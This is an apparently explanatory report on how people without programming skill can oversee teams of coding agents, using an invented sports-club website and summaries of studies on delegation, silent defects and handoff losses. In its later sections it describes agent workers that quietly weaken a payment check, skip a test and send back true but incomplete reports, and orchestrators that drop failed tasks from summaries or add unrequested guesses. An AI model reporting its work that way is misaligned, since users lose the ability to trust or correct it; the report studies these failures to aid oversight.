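# Overseeing teams of coding agents without the skill to check their work

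## Coding agents that manage other agents, and the people who use them

A coding agent is a program that writes and changes software in response to requests in ordinary language. It combines a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, with conventional software that lets the model open files, run commands and read the output. The main products of late 2026 also let one agent start others, give each a part of the job and combine the results. Both professional programmers and people who have never written code use these products. Replit, a company whose tool builds and publishes applications from a chat window, tells newcomers that they need no technical knowledge. Someone still has to accept the finished software, and that person may be unable to tell whether it is sound.

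### The agent loop

A language model by itself only produces text. It becomes an agent when other software treats some of that text as commands. According to Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, its coding product Claude Code runs in a cycle in which the model evaluates the request, calls tools, receives the results, and repeats until the task is complete. In practice, the model decides when the task is complete and gives a final answer instead of calling another tool. A tool is any operation that the surrounding software can perform for the model, such as searching a folder, editing a file, or running a test (a small program that checks whether another program behaves as expected). In an example from Anthropic, a user types "fix the failing tests" and the agent runs the tests, reads the errors, searches for the relevant files, reads and edits them, and runs the tests again. Nobody sets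 that sequence in advance, because the model chooses each step after reading the results of the previous ones.

Developers call the software around the model the harness. *Code as Agent Harness* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, lists the tools, memory, permission limits and channels for feedback to the model as parts of it. Much of what protects a user is in the harness. Claude Code, for instance, now normally starts in a mode where an automatic classifier reviews most actions and blocks the risky ones instead of asking the user. It also saves a copy of each file before the agent edits it, so the user can undo the edit. Anthropic warns that these copies do not cover databases or software that is already online, which is where a mistake with members' payments would do damage.

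A model's context is the text available to it at a given step, including the request, the files it has opened, the output of commands, and its own earlier replies. Context has a size limit. When a long job approaches that limit, Claude Code summarizes the conversation, and detailed instructions from the beginning may be lost. This is one of the main reasons to divide a job among several agents, each with its own context.

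### A membership site for a sports club

Suppose the secretary of a sports club types a request for a website where people can join and pay the yearly fee, with parents paying for juniors. The site should also store everyone's contact details, along with medical notes that only the coaches may read. The example is invented, but current products take steps similar to those below.

The agent that receives this message acts as the orchestrator. It divides the job into tasks, assigns them to other agents, called workers, and is responsible to the secretary for the result. It first plans each task. In Replit's version, the plan describes what the agent will do and what "done" looks like, and the user can accept the tasks or ask for changes. The secretary sees four sensible titles and accepts. The orchestrator then writes a brief for each worker, and each worker later sends back a report.

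| Worker | Brief, shortened | Report, shortened |
|---|---|---|
| Member records | Create storage for names, contact details, dates of birth, parents' accounts and medical notes. | Created the storage. Sample records load. |
| Accounts | Build sign-up and login pages on the member records. Parents can register juniors. | Sign-up and login work. All tests pass. |
| Payments | Connect a card-payment service. Charge the yearly fee and mark the member as paid. | A trial payment went through and the member's status changed. |
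| Staff pages | Build a member list for the secretary. Show medical notes to coaches and hide them from everyone else. | Built the pages. An ordinary member does not see the notes. |

None of the four workers has read the secretary's message. Each has only its brief and what it finds in the project's files, so only one has received the rule about coaches. The worker that designed the storage can tell that medical notes exist but would have to guess that they are confidential.

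Three of the workers need the member records before they can do anything useful. Replit's agent detects such dependencies and makes the later tasks wait. Its workers build in isolated copies of the project, and when the secretary applies their changes to the main version, the agent reconciles any that conflict without asking the secretary how. At the end, the secretary gets a message that the site is ready, members can join and pay, coaches can read medical notes, and all tests pass.

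By then the secretary's few sentences have become a plan, then four briefs, then code, then four reports, and finally one paragraph. Each point where a brief, a file or a report is passed on is a handoff, and information can be lost at each one.

### What workers pass back and what users see

Vendors mostly call the workers "subagents". According to *Create custom subagents*, in Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, an ordinary worker starts with a fresh context and sees neither the conversation nor the files the orchestrator has read. The orchestrator writes it a message summarising the task, even when the user chooses the worker by name. A user can avoid relying on that message alone by using a "fork", a worker that inherits the whole conversation, or by putting rules in the project's file of standing instructions, which most other workers load. Someone who builds a site through a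 chat window is unlikely to know about either option.

Lovable, another service that builds web applications from a chat, limits its workers to searching, inspecting and reviewing, and only the main agent can change the project. These workers, too, know only what their briefing contains. OpenAI's service for developers who build their own agents gives each worker a separate context, but all workers share one set of files. OpenAI tells developers that agents editing the same files must coordinate their changes.

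According to Anthropic, a Claude Code worker may open dozens of files, but only its final message returns to the agent that started it. Workers can start their own workers, up to five levels deep in the July 2026 documentation, and only the top worker's summary reaches the main conversation. OpenAI's Codex and ChatGPT Work also combine the workers' summaries into a single response.

By default, the user sees even less. In Anthropic's example of a Claude Code transcript, a delegation takes up one row, with the worker's name and a few words about its task. Lovable shows a card with a row for each worker, and the user can click a row to see the files the worker inspected, the searches it ran and its findings. If the user asked for research, Lovable typically presents those findings, but if the user asked it to build something, it may, in Lovable's words, "use the findings quietly" and carry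 on. Replit shows the most. For each finished background task, the user gets a work log, test results and a live preview, and chooses whether to apply or dismiss the changes.

An ordinary worker in Claude Code has no tool for asking the user a question. It can trigger a request for permission to run a command, which appears in the main conversation with the worker's name on it, but it can't use that request to get advice on what the club wants. If the payments worker is unsure whether a junior who turns eighteen in March owes the adult fee, it has to guess or leave the question to the orchestrator, which may not have the answer either.

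The user does not always choose to have a team. Lovable starts workers automatically. According to a June 2026 version of OpenAI's documentation, Codex started them only on explicit request, but by September ChatGPT's highest setting, Ultra, could delegate without being asked. For very large jobs, Claude Code can write a script that runs many workers at once, and Anthropic suggests this for changes across 500 files. According to Anthropic's *Introducing dynamic workflows in Claude Code*, the first time this happens, Claude Code shows what is about to run and asks for confirmation. A programmer can make some sense of that screen, but the club secretary may not understand what they are confirming.

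### Why systems use workers, and what they cost

The vendors' first argument is that workers keep clutter out of the orchestrator's conversation. Test logs, search results and abandoned attempts can otherwise pile up in a long conversation and bury the requirements, a problem that OpenAI's *Subagents* calls context pollution. Workers also save time, since independent tasks that run side by side take only as long as the slowest of them. An orchestrator can withhold tools that a worker does not need, or send routine work to a cheaper model. It can also assign one agent to do a task and another to check it, as Anthropic's *Building effective human-agent teams* (2026) recommends.

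A team costs more to run than a single agent, however, because each worker does its own reading and reasoning. The team therefore consumes more tokens, the fragments of text by which vendors measure use. OpenAI also advises caution when several agents write code in parallel, because their edits may conflict, and suggests starting with tasks that mostly involve reading.

In *When to Use Subagents*, Yuan, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested when delegation helps. They treat a job as a chain of steps and count a later step as dependent on an earlier one if deleting the earlier one from the agent's history would make the later action markedly worse. When these dependencies are drawn as a graph, some jobs form clusters joined by a single link, which they call a bridge edge. Removing that link would split the graph into separate pieces. They propose handing work to a new agent only at bridge edges,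 where little information has to be passed on.

Splitting a job between agents can reduce rereading. An agent rereads its history at every step, so if rereading each past step takes one unit of work, a job of 100 steps takes 0 + 1 + 2 and so on up to 99, or 4,950 units. Two agents with 50 steps each use 1,225 units apiece. If the second also carries one result from the first through all its steps, that adds 50, for a total of 2,500. Yuan and colleagues prove that splitting a job at a bridge edge, the only link between two parts of it, never increases this total. The proof assumes that the whole course of the job is known beforehand, whereas an orchestrator has to guess where the links will be. It also leaves out the summarising that current products do when context fills up.

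In the experiments, the guesses were often poor. The researchers compared a single agent with three published general-purpose methods for dividing work and with their own method, SAIGE, which starts a worker only at a predicted bridge edge. No method could use more than four agents. The scores below are for the model DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

| Benchmark | Single agent | Three general methods | SAIGE |
|---|---|---|---|
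| Command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench 2.1) | 76.7 | 67.5 to 71.5 | 75.5 |
| Building a whole program from a written specification (NL2Repo) | 48.7 | 41.0 to 47.4 | 49.2 |
| Research reports (Deep Research Bench II) | 51.5 | 48.4 to 54.4 | 55.2 |
| Everyday tasks (AgentIF-OneDay) | 53.6 | 52.7 to 65.9 | 71.8 |

On both coding benchmarks, all three general methods did worse than one agent working alone. The same was true with a second model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and with that model even SAIGE did slightly worse than the single agent on code. Dividing the work mostly helped on research and everyday tasks. The general methods also used 12 to 31 percent more input tokens than the single DeepSeek agent on the command-line tasks, and they wrote about three times as much text on the research reports. On the everyday tasks, SAIGE's score peaked at 71.8 with four agents and fell to 64.0 with six, while its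 input tokens nearly doubled. The researchers varied the number of agents only on the two non-coding benchmarks, so this test does not establish the best team size for software.

Yuan and colleagues went through the records afterwards and found that the coding jobs had fewer bridge edges, which is how they explain the difference. This fits the club's site, where login, payments and staff pages all depend on how the first worker arranged the member records, so a change there affects everything else. The study did not test the orchestrators inside Claude Code, Replit or Lovable, which may divide work better than the published methods, and it scored results without reporting how long they took. Still, it gives no reason to think that a team would build the secretary a better site than one agent would. The case for a team here depends on speed and on whether a separate checker catches any mistakes.

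### The person who has to accept the work

The computer scientist Andrej Karpathy coined the term "vibe coding" in February 2025. It means describing to a model what a program should do, accepting the code without reading it, and judging the result by how it runs. Many people now use the term for building any software by prompting. An experienced programmer who vibe codes can still read the code properly later, but a non-expert user can't check it that way. In this report, a "non-expert user" is someone who can say what the software should do but cannot judge its code.

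Such a person may be an expert in something else, which often matters more for the software. The secretary knows that two families share one email address, that the coaches change every season, and that the treasurer wants fees before the league registers its players. A professional programmer wouldn't know any of this, and an agent won't have the information unless somebody writes it down where the agent can find it. But knowledge of the problem and skill in code expose different errors. The secretary, who has only the first, could miss that the payment page accepts the price sent by the visitor's browser without checking it, which a programmer would notice within minutes.

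Replit's advice to its users suits that kind of knowledge quite well. Before building, they should ask whether the plan solves the right problem and whether anything is missing. Afterwards, they should open the preview, try to complete the main action, and look for changes they did not request. The secretary can do all of this. The secretary logs in as an ordinary member, sees no medical notes on the screen, and is satisfied. But a page can hide information that the storage behind it still sends to anyone who requests it directly, and finding out whether this storage does so takes knowledge of code. The secretary can't rely on the message that all tests pass, because the agents wrote the tests from the same briefs.

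In its write-up of a 2025 talk by Replit's Michele Catasta on agents that run for hours, the conference organiser AI Engineer raises the related question of whether the person waiting knows how to intervene when something goes wrong. Intervening is harder with a team of agents. A secretary using a single agent at least wrote the instructions it followed, but an orchestrator writes the briefs for its agents, and by default the secretary does not see them. Replit's task plans come closest to an exception, since the user can open and revise them before work begins. Not seeing the briefs is a loss because they are in ordinary prose, and someone who cannot read code could still read the one for the member records and notice that it never mentions the coaches.

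AI safety researchers use the term "scalable oversight" for the general problem of how people can supervise work they aren't able to evaluate themselves. Much of their research concerns future systems whose output no human could judge unaided. The secretary's problem is milder because many programmers could check the club's site, though the club has not hired one.

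## What users without programming skill can and cannot judge

People who do not write software for a living often get what they ask for from a coding agent. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by some 235,000 people, from October 2025 to April 2026. In sessions that added or changed at least one line of code, people in software occupations achieved what Anthropic counts as verified success 34 percent of the time, compared with 29 percent for everyone else. Including partial successes, the rates were 89 and 88 percent. Managers did slightly better than software engineers.

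Users' knowledge of the task mattered more than their occupation. A model read each transcript and rated the user from novice to expert, based on how precisely they gave directions, what they asked Claude to verify, and whether they corrected Claude or Claude corrected them. An accountant who has never used Python counts as an expert if they spell out the reconciliation rules a script must enforce and catch the case it gets wrong. Novices' sessions reached verified success 15 percent of the time, compared with 28 to 33 percent for sessions rated intermediate or higher. In sessions that ran into trouble, such as a failed test, novices gave up without any code 19 percent of the time, compared with 5 to 7 percent for other users. Anthropic compared sessions of the same kind, estimated value, month and subject, so differences in the tasks users chose are unlikely to explain the whole gap.

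The club secretary might well count as an expert on fees and family memberships, and by these figures that expertise helps a good deal. How much it helps depends on what "verified success" means.

### What counts as success

One model read the transcript of each session and judged whether the user had done what they set out to do. Other models then looked for evidence for and against. Nobody at Anthropic inspected the software itself. A session counted as a verified success if the judgement was favourable and the transcript contained at least one hard signal: passing tests, changes saved to the project's history that match the work, or the user's explicit approval.

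All of these are proxy signals, which are easy to observe and stand in for the outcome the user wants. The club's website would have had every one of them. Its tests passed, the agents saved their changes, and the secretary would have typed that it looked great. The session would have counted as a verified success even if anyone who bypassed the page could read the medical notes. An error that leaves the software running and the available checks passing is called a silent defect. A silent defect affects Anthropic's measure only if it is discovered during the session.

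Anthropic's researchers acknowledge that they could not see what happened to the code afterwards, and they suggest that managers may score well partly because they tend to say when they are satisfied. The ratings of expertise and success also come from the same transcripts, so a user who writes precisely and confirms each result may get higher ratings on both. The five-point gap between occupations is therefore good evidence that people outside software reach an apparently finished result nearly as often as programmers do, but weak evidence that their software is as sound.

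There is also some evidence that a background in computing still matters. The main finding of *Computer Science Achievement and Writing Skills Predict Vibe Coding Proficiency* (2026) is in its title. The researchers built a platform that hid the source code, so the better computer science students did not get their advantage from reading it. They may have known what to ask for, or what to try when the result looked wrong.

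### Knowing the risk without being able to check

Non-programmers are about as wary of flaws in AI-written code as professional developers are. *From Prompting to Verification* (Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe, 2026) surveyed 162 people who vibe code, split equally among people with no formal programming training, novices, and professional developers. All three groups tended to agree that the code is useful for prototypes but often flawed, and were neutral or agreed mildly that it looks correct while hiding deeper problems.

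The groups differed when the researchers asked what people do about it. The table gives each group's median answer, from 1 (strong disagreement) to 5 (strong agreement).

| Statement, shortened | Non-developers | Novices | Professionals |
|---|---|---|---|
| I run the code without checking it first | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| I test or review it carefully before use | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| I trust it even when I don't fully understand it | 3.5 | 3 | 3 |
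| After an error I prompt again instead of debugging by hand | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| I sometimes give up because I can't understand the code | 4 | 3 | 2 |

Only the differences in the last two rows are statistically significant. When asked separately how often they check the code before using it, about 45 percent of professionals answered "always". Non-developers tended to report checking less often, and were the only group in which anyone answered "never".

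The second and fifth rows seem to conflict. The typical non-developer claims to test or review the code carefully but also admits to giving up because the code makes no sense to them. The most likely explanation is that people interpret "test or review" differently, and many non-developers take it to mean running the program and looking at the result. That is a real check, and sometimes a good one, but it can only find problems that are visible in the result.

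Fawzy and colleagues call the pattern a perception-action gap, and they present it as a hypothesis because all their survey data is self-reported. Their questions also asked about flaws in general, so the answers don't show whether a non-developer who agrees that the code "hides deeper problems" knows what such a problem might be. The group of non-developers also included some people who program, since only 46.3 percent said they never code without AI.

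A follow-up analysis suggests that practice is the cause. The group labels no longer predicted anything once the researchers accounted for how long people had used these tools and how many hours they spent coding without them. People who spent more hours coding without the tools checked more often and re-prompted less. This is discouraging for the secretary, who will never put in those hours. In a team of agents, re-prompting sends the complaint back to the orchestrator that wrote the briefs. If a brief left out the rule about coaches, telling the orchestrator that "something is wrong with the notes page" may not bring the rule back.

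### An experiment with planted defects

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) gave 36 participants a coding agent and planted errors in its work to see how people check, not just how they say they check. Every participant knew at least the basics of the programming language Python. Each completed six short tasks. In each task, the agent wrote a single function for a job that a gym's office software might do, such as merging class times, reconciling charges, building class rosters or ordering a waitlist.

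Each participant met three conditions, twice each. In one, the agent's code was correct and passed automatic checks. In another, the code passed the same checks but had a silent defect that broke a less obvious requirement or failed in an unusual case. In the third, the code was plainly wrong and failed the checks, and a comment explained the problem. Participants had to pass the checks before handing in the work. They could also read and edit the code, run it on their own inputs, and question the agent. The researchers had warned them that the checks covered only basic functions and did not guarantee that every requirement was met.

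Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with a recorded outcome, or 39 percent. Success rose with self-rated skill in Python:

| Self-rated skill | Participants | Silent defects resolved |
|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 6 | 16.7% |
| Intermediate | 23 | 39.1% |
| Advanced | 7 | 57.1% |

The beginners' figure is only a rough indication, because it amounts to about two defects in twelve attempts. Even the advanced group let more than two in five defects through. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference, which suggests that non-expert users will not become good checkers just by delegating a lot.

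Participants' confidence gave almost no warning that they had missed a defect. When the defect was silent and they missed it, 79 percent of their ratings (34 of 43) were still 4 or 5 out of 5 for confidence that the solution met every requirement. In the first round, their confidence averaged 4.30 on tasks where they fixed the defect and 4.12 on tasks where they missed it. If an orchestrator asked the user "Are you happy with this?" before publishing the club's site, the answer would do very little to reveal such defects.

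The time participants spent was more informative. They averaged 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 on the others, though some of the extra time presumably went into fixing it. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were also somewhat informative when compared with their own usual ratings. Sixteen people caught one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated their checking almost one point higher on the task where they caught the defect.

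### Where the checking went wrong

Most participants who missed a defect had made some attempt to check the code. Dissanayake and colleagues traced all 71 cases through the steps that lead to a fix.

| Step reached | Cases |
|---|---|
| Silent defect present, outcome recorded | 71 |
| Made at least one check beyond the compulsory one | 65 |
| Checked a risk connected with the task's requirements | 40 |
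| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect from that evidence | 30 |
| Fixed it by this route | 26 |
| Fixed it by another route | 2 |

The billing task shows what the steps involve. The function had to add up a member's charges, subtract refunds and ignore cancelled amounts, but the planted defect made it ignore refunds as well. Running the supplied example again might not reveal the defect. A test with a cancelled charge might not either, although cancellations are sensible to test. A charge of 40 followed by a refund of 40 reveals it, because the balance should be zero and the program gives 40.

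The number of cases dropped most, by far, between those with some extra check and those with a relevant one. In 23 cases, participants made only generic checks, such as rerunning the existing example or asking the agent to "check" its own work without naming a risk. One participant said of the supplied tests and the compulsory check, "when both passed, I assumed the solution was correct". Another noticed that the example never mixed capital and small letters, although the requirements said that capitals should make no difference, and found the fault by testing a mixture.

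This loss has less to do with reading code than one might expect. Thinking of the refund takes some familiarity with billing, so a club treasurer would probably think of it sooner than many programmers. Participants caught the billing defect 75 percent of the time, the highest rate of the six. They caught only 25 percent of the defects in the attendance task, where a member who checked in to two classes appeared on just one roster, though anyone who runs classes could describe a test for this in a sentence. The lowest rate was 8 percent, for code that merged two back-to-back bookings into one. All of these defects break ordinary rules of the business, so someone who knows it has a fair chance of finding them if the software lets them try the right case.

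This is an inference from the kinds of defects Dissanayake and colleagues used, since they did not recruit gym managers. The participants also had the full written requirements in front of them. A secretary who never wrote down that back-to-back hall bookings must stay separate could easily forget to test it.

The last step, fixing a defect once someone has recognised it, may now matter less for a non-expert user. *SWEeper-Bench* (2026) tested five agents on 200 tasks drawn from real repairs to web applications. All five passed about 96 percent of the tasks when given a detailed description of the bug instead of an open-ended request. If agents can usually repair a well-described fault, what remains is to notice the fault and describe it, and the secretary can sometimes do both.

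### Why success makes people check less

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system's recommendation instead of looking for independent evidence. Psychologists studied it long before language models, along with the related habit of monitoring a reliable system less and less closely. In the 1980s the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an irony that applies here, which is that automating routine work turns people into supervisors but takes away the practice that would prepare them to step in.

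*User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) summarises earlier research in which people who wrote their own spreadsheets were far more likely to accept a wrong value than to reject a right one. Simply seeing the spreadsheet produce values made them more confident in it. A finished website with a logo, menus and a working payment page gives a much stronger impression that it works correctly.

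A visible failure can break the habit, perhaps only briefly. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants who had just seen the checks fail resolved 12 of 24 silent defects in the next task. When one correct task came in between, they resolved 1 of 11. The second figure comes from only six people, and the tasks differed in difficulty, although the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for that. They call the result suggestive. Overall, participants caught 40 percent of silent defects after a visible failure and 39 percent before one.

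The effect of feedback on real mistakes may last longer. Halfway through, participants learned how their first three solutions had performed, and the share of silent defects they resolved rose from 27.8 percent in the first round to 51.4 percent in the second. They made extra checks about as often as before, but targeted them better and interpreted the results better. Practice with the tasks may account for part of the improvement. The secretary gets no such feedback from a silent defect until it does harm, and each uneventful week makes the site look more trustworthy.

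### People who have never programmed

All 36 participants could program, and even the few who called themselves beginners could read and write simple scripts. They worked with one controlled agent on tasks that took minutes, and they could see the code. Some said afterwards that the tasks felt low-stakes. A secretary responsible for children's medical notes might take more care, but would also have to judge much larger software, with parts written by several agents.

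There is little evidence on true non-programmers. *Vibe Coding in Practice* (Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe, 2025) claims that people without formal training often cannot reliably detect errors in AI-generated code, even after an explicit warning, and cites a 2025 case study by Yuvraj Virk and Dongyu Liu of business users analysing data. It also summarises a study by Molly Feldman and Carolyn Anderson in which people with no programming training used AI to write basic programs. According to that summary, they got working code but struggled to express what they wanted and to verify that the code was correct.

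*Vibe Coding with Google AI Studio Case Study* (2026) gives a more hopeful account. It describes a woman trained in educational management, with no experience of software development, who built an application for organising school trips, a real problem for her and her colleagues. She wrote a specification, had Google's tool build the application, tested it, and had the bugs corrected. The tool made significant mistakes, but she got her application without expert help. This shows that someone who knows the work the software is for can find faults and get them repaired. One success can't show how often that happens, or how many faults of other kinds such a person would overlook.

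No experiment yet seems to have planted silent defects in a complete application and asked people who have never programmed to find them. The 16.7 percent for beginners is a poor substitute, and it could be too high or too low. Someone who cannot read code has fewer ways to look for a defect, but the secretary would be checking the rules of a club they know, while those beginners were checking the rules of an imaginary gym.

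### How professionals keep control

Experienced programmers have more ways to check an agent's work, and they also let it do less between checks. Huang, Reyna and colleagues (2025), in *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control*, watched 13 developers working with agents and surveyed 99 more, all with at least three years of professional experience. Two of those observed had plans of about 70 steps, but neither let the agent carry out more than six at a time. Across the group, the median was 1.8 steps per prompt. Those adding features either wrote the plan themselves or revised the agent's draft, and nine of the 13, all working in areas they knew, carefully reviewed every change.

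Three developers working outside their own field are a closer comparison for the secretary. They closely watched the agent's decisions and how the program behaved, though they did not necessarily read the code. Two refused to let the agent install extra software packages, and one tracked down a fault with a debugger, a tool that pauses a program so the user can examine its inner workings. They relied on general knowledge of how software goes wrong, which the secretary lacks.

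The secretary can copy some of this, because asking for one feature at a time, reading the plan, and trying each feature before requesting the next take more patience than programming skill. Using an orchestrator makes this harder, since a team of agents is meant to complete many steps between messages to the user.

The title of the study by Huang and colleagues is a little too sweeping, since Fawzy and colleagues found 54 professionals who do vibe code. The observations also date from August to October 2025, and today's agents can handle longer tasks. The survey still bears directly on the secretary, because some developers wanted to keep for themselves the decisions in which the secretary is the expert. Fifteen respondents called agents unsuitable for business logic or work that needs knowledge of the field, and only two called them suitable. Twelve said that agents could not replace human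 expertise or decisions, and nobody disagreed.

### What delegation does to understanding

Putting a member who can program in charge of the agents would help a club, but perhaps less than it expects, because even programmers understand code less well when agents write it for them.

In *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026), Balepur, Baumler and colleagues had 54 computer science students build a tic-tac-toe variant as a web game. Half used an agent that edited their files directly. The other half used a chatbot that gave only short, generic snippets, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. Afterwards everyone answered twelve questions about their own code, such as which functions it contained and what would happen if a certain line changed.

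The agent group finished faster and made more accurate games, but scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower on the questions, which is conventionally considered a large effect. Both groups then had to add features with only the chatbot to help. The agent group did not do much better than the other group, even though it started from better code. After the researchers adjusted for the quality of that starting code, the agent group did worse.

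Among students who used the agent, weak coders submitted games as accurate as strong coders' games but understood their own less well. A finished product is therefore weak evidence of whether the person who had it built could maintain it. A club that picks its volunteer by looking at sites the candidates made with an agent could choose badly.

Students who reviewed the agent's changes more carefully tended to show better understanding. Those who accepted changes file by file averaged 78 percent on the questions, against 62 percent for those who accepted them by simply typing the next prompt. The groups had seven and six people, and the careful reviewers also tended to have stronger skills to begin with, yet even they averaged less than the chatbot group. Most students who used the agent still preferred it, and one said, "I didn't have to think at all."

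In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026) had 35 students, academic staff and developers write one short program alone and another with the help of a chat model. The researchers then planted errors in both programs and asked the participants to find them. On average, the participants worked 20 percent faster on the code they had written alone and found 11 percent more of the errors. The difference was modest, but the programs were tiny and the participants had finished them within the same session. Those who had relied heavily on the model and engaged little with the task understood markedly less.

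Neither experiment used an orchestrator with workers. A volunteer directing a whole team would see even less of the code being written, so there is little reason to expect them to understand it better.

### What shows on the screen and what does not

Users without programming skill can generally judge a part of the software if a mistake in it would show during ordinary use. A club secretary, for example, can judge the screens, the order of steps in a process, and whether the software follows the club's rules. The secretary mostly cannot judge access rules, backups or the handling of simultaneous requests, because these can be broken while every page looks right.

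| Part of the club's site | What the secretary can try | What this leaves unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Fees | Register a junior who turns eighteen in March and look at the price | Whether a visitor can send a lower price to the payment service |
| Medical notes | Log in as an ordinary member and look for them | Whether the storage releases them to someone who bypasses the page |
| Hall bookings | Book two back-to-back sessions and see whether both appear | What happens when two people book the same hour at the same moment |
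| Backups | Find the message that last night's backup finished | Whether anyone could restore the site from it |

Some faults in the middle column are still easy to miss. The bugs in *SWEeper-Bench* appear only after a particular series of actions. For example, a shared board never shows up in a colleague's sidebar, or a checkout page rejects a coupon that the shopping cart had accepted. Users can see these bugs without reading code, but only if they log in as the colleague or continue to the checkout. A secretary who looks at each page once will miss them, because each page can look fine on its own. Following one family from registration to payment to the coach's list is a better test than inspecting every page separately.

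One person clicking through a site, however carefully, cannot test simultaneous use, which programmers call concurrency. Suppose one place is left on a junior course. A parent presses "book", and the site checks the number of places and finds one. Before it has recorded the booking, a second parent presses "book", and the site again finds one place. It then records both bookings, and the course has one child too many. The secretary, making one booking at a time, sees the count go from one to zero and the next attempt fail, as it should. A programmer would test this with a short script that sends two bookings at once, or would check whether the code makes the second request wait.

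Backups and access rules are similarly hard to judge by using the site. A backup can fail for months without changing any page, and the club may not find out until it needs the backup. Access rules have to cover every possible request, including those that no button on the site sends.

The secretary is still the right person to say what these hidden parts must do. Only the club can decide that coaches but not the treasurer may read medical notes, or that it could tolerate losing one day's registrations but not a year's. An orchestrator can also make some hidden properties visible. For example, it could restore last night's backup into a private copy of the site and ask the secretary to look for a member who joined yesterday. If the name is missing, the secretary will know, without reading any code, that something is wrong with the backups.

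## What is lost when tasks are handed down and results reported back

An orchestrator rewrites the user's request before a worker acts on it and condenses the workers' reports before the user reads them. Information can be lost at either step without anyone noticing.

### From the request to the briefs

Some requirements are missing from the original request. The secretary asked for a yearly fee but did not mention that the club's year begins in September. The payments worker has to pick a rule and sensibly makes each fee last twelve months from the date of payment, but nothing on the site marks this as a guess. A member who joins in June has then paid for most of the following season, and the treasurer finds out in September, when the money does not arrive.

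Orchestrators add their own guesses to the tasks they hand down. *Lost in Delegation* (2026) examined this in search tasks, where an orchestrator rewrites a question for a worker that looks up the answer. For questions about books, orchestrators often added an author or the type of publication, such as "novel". GPT-5 added the type in up to 98 percent of queries in one setting. For books too recent for its training data, only 4 to 6 percent of those additions were correct. The worker can't tell which words came from the user.

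A brief can also omit something the orchestrator knew, such as the rule that only coaches may read medical notes. Without that rule, the worker that built the storage followed its brief and passed its tests, but it kept the notes with the phone numbers under the same access rules.

Two workers can receive briefs that look complete and still make incompatible assumptions. The accounts worker lets parents register juniors under the parent's email address. The payments worker assumes that each address belongs to one member, and marks that member as paid. When a mother pays for her daughter, the site records the mother as a paid-up member and the daughter as still owing. The trial payment did not reveal this because the worker had tested with an invented adult who paid his own fee.

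There is little direct evidence on such losses between an orchestrator and a coding worker. The closest match is *AppSci-Bench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents can build and improve other agents. Its orchestrator sends a coding worker a task and some context as free text, and every call starts a new conversation. When a required detail was missing from the result, the researchers looked for where it was lost. They call it a hand-off loss if the orchestrator had the detail but never passed it on, an elicitation gap if the orchestrator never obtained it, and an implementation error if the worker had it and still went wrong.

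One example of a hand-off loss comes from a run in which the model Opus 4.8 was building a tool to review contracts. The orchestrator had been told that each document would arrive in a field named "file_data", but its brief to the worker mentioned the files without giving that name. The worker wrote code that looked under three other plausible names, so the finished tool never read the contract it was supposed to review. One example can't show how often this happens, but it shows that a capable model can fail to pass on a detail from its own instructions.

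The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Only the secretary can supply the missing information about the club's year, so the orchestrator has to ask. The rule about coaches was already in the request, so a fuller brief would have been enough.

The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) recommends that a brief state the exact question, the permitted sources and actions, the format of the answer, the criteria for success, and when to stop and report uncertainty. The orchestrator in *AppSci-Bench* had only general guidance, such as "Include relevant context", so it had to decide what was relevant. In *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* (2026), where a team of agents writes computer-checked proofs, the orchestrator can attach standing notes to a brief, including a list of statements already known to be false. The club could similarly put its rule about coaches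 in the file of standing instructions that most Claude Code workers load. The rule would then reach the storage worker even if the orchestrator left it out of the brief.

The choice of model also matters. *The Harness Effect* (2026) scored six models on delegation within one company-oriented system. The best two scored 0.86 and 0.85, while the fast models scored 0.42 to 0.45. Running the whole team on a cheap model may therefore save money but weaken delegation, the step where requirements go missing.

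### From the work to the final message

Suppose the payments worker runs for an hour. After three failed attempts to receive the card service's confirmation that the money has arrived, it instead marks members as paid when their browser returns from the payment page. It skips the test with a declined card. It also notes that it is unclear how a refund should affect a membership. It then reports that a trial payment went through and the member's status changed.

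Everything in the worker's report is true. The orchestrator combines it with three other reports and tells the secretary that members can join and pay. The worker's record includes the failed attempts, the skipped test and the doubt about refunds, but the secretary has no reason to open it.

Shortening a report can also make a guess look like a fact. In one run described in *Lost in Delegation*, a worker guessed the year 1913, and the orchestrator adopted it as the final answer.

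A team of agents can find the correct answer and still fail to report it. *ArcticSwarm* (Yoon, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which an orchestrator gives research tasks to as many as 16 agents, which post their findings on a shared board. The system was run with GPT-5 on 1,266 difficult questions that required searching the web. The team got 335 wrong on the first marking, and in 58 percent of those cases the right answer appeared repeatedly in its records. Some of these runs ended without any answer. In others, the team had seen both the right answer and a wrong one, and submitted the wrong one.

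The orchestrator also answered many questions without getting results from every task it had handed out. Of the 9,016 tasks, 7.0 percent ended in an error and 5.5 percent were still running when it gave its final answer. Together these affected 36.3 percent of the questions.

| State of the workers at the final answer | Questions | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| No task had failed or was still running | 806 | 81.6% |
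| At least one task had failed | 256 | 64.1% |
| At least one task was still running | 278 | 52.2% |

Some questions are in both of the last two rows. Harder questions take longer and give workers more chances to fail, so the missing results explain only part of the lower accuracy, and these figures cannot show how much. About nine in ten of the failed tasks failed because of faults in outside services, such as a lost connection to the model provider, rather than a worker's bad reasoning.

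Yoon and colleagues studied research, not coding. When a coding worker fails, it sometimes leaves an obvious gap, such as a missing page. But if the worker assigned to test the club's access rules crashes, the site looks the same as it would after a successful test. The secretary needs to know that the test never finished, but an orchestrator that summarises only the reports it received will leave that out.

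### The MAST catalogue of team failures

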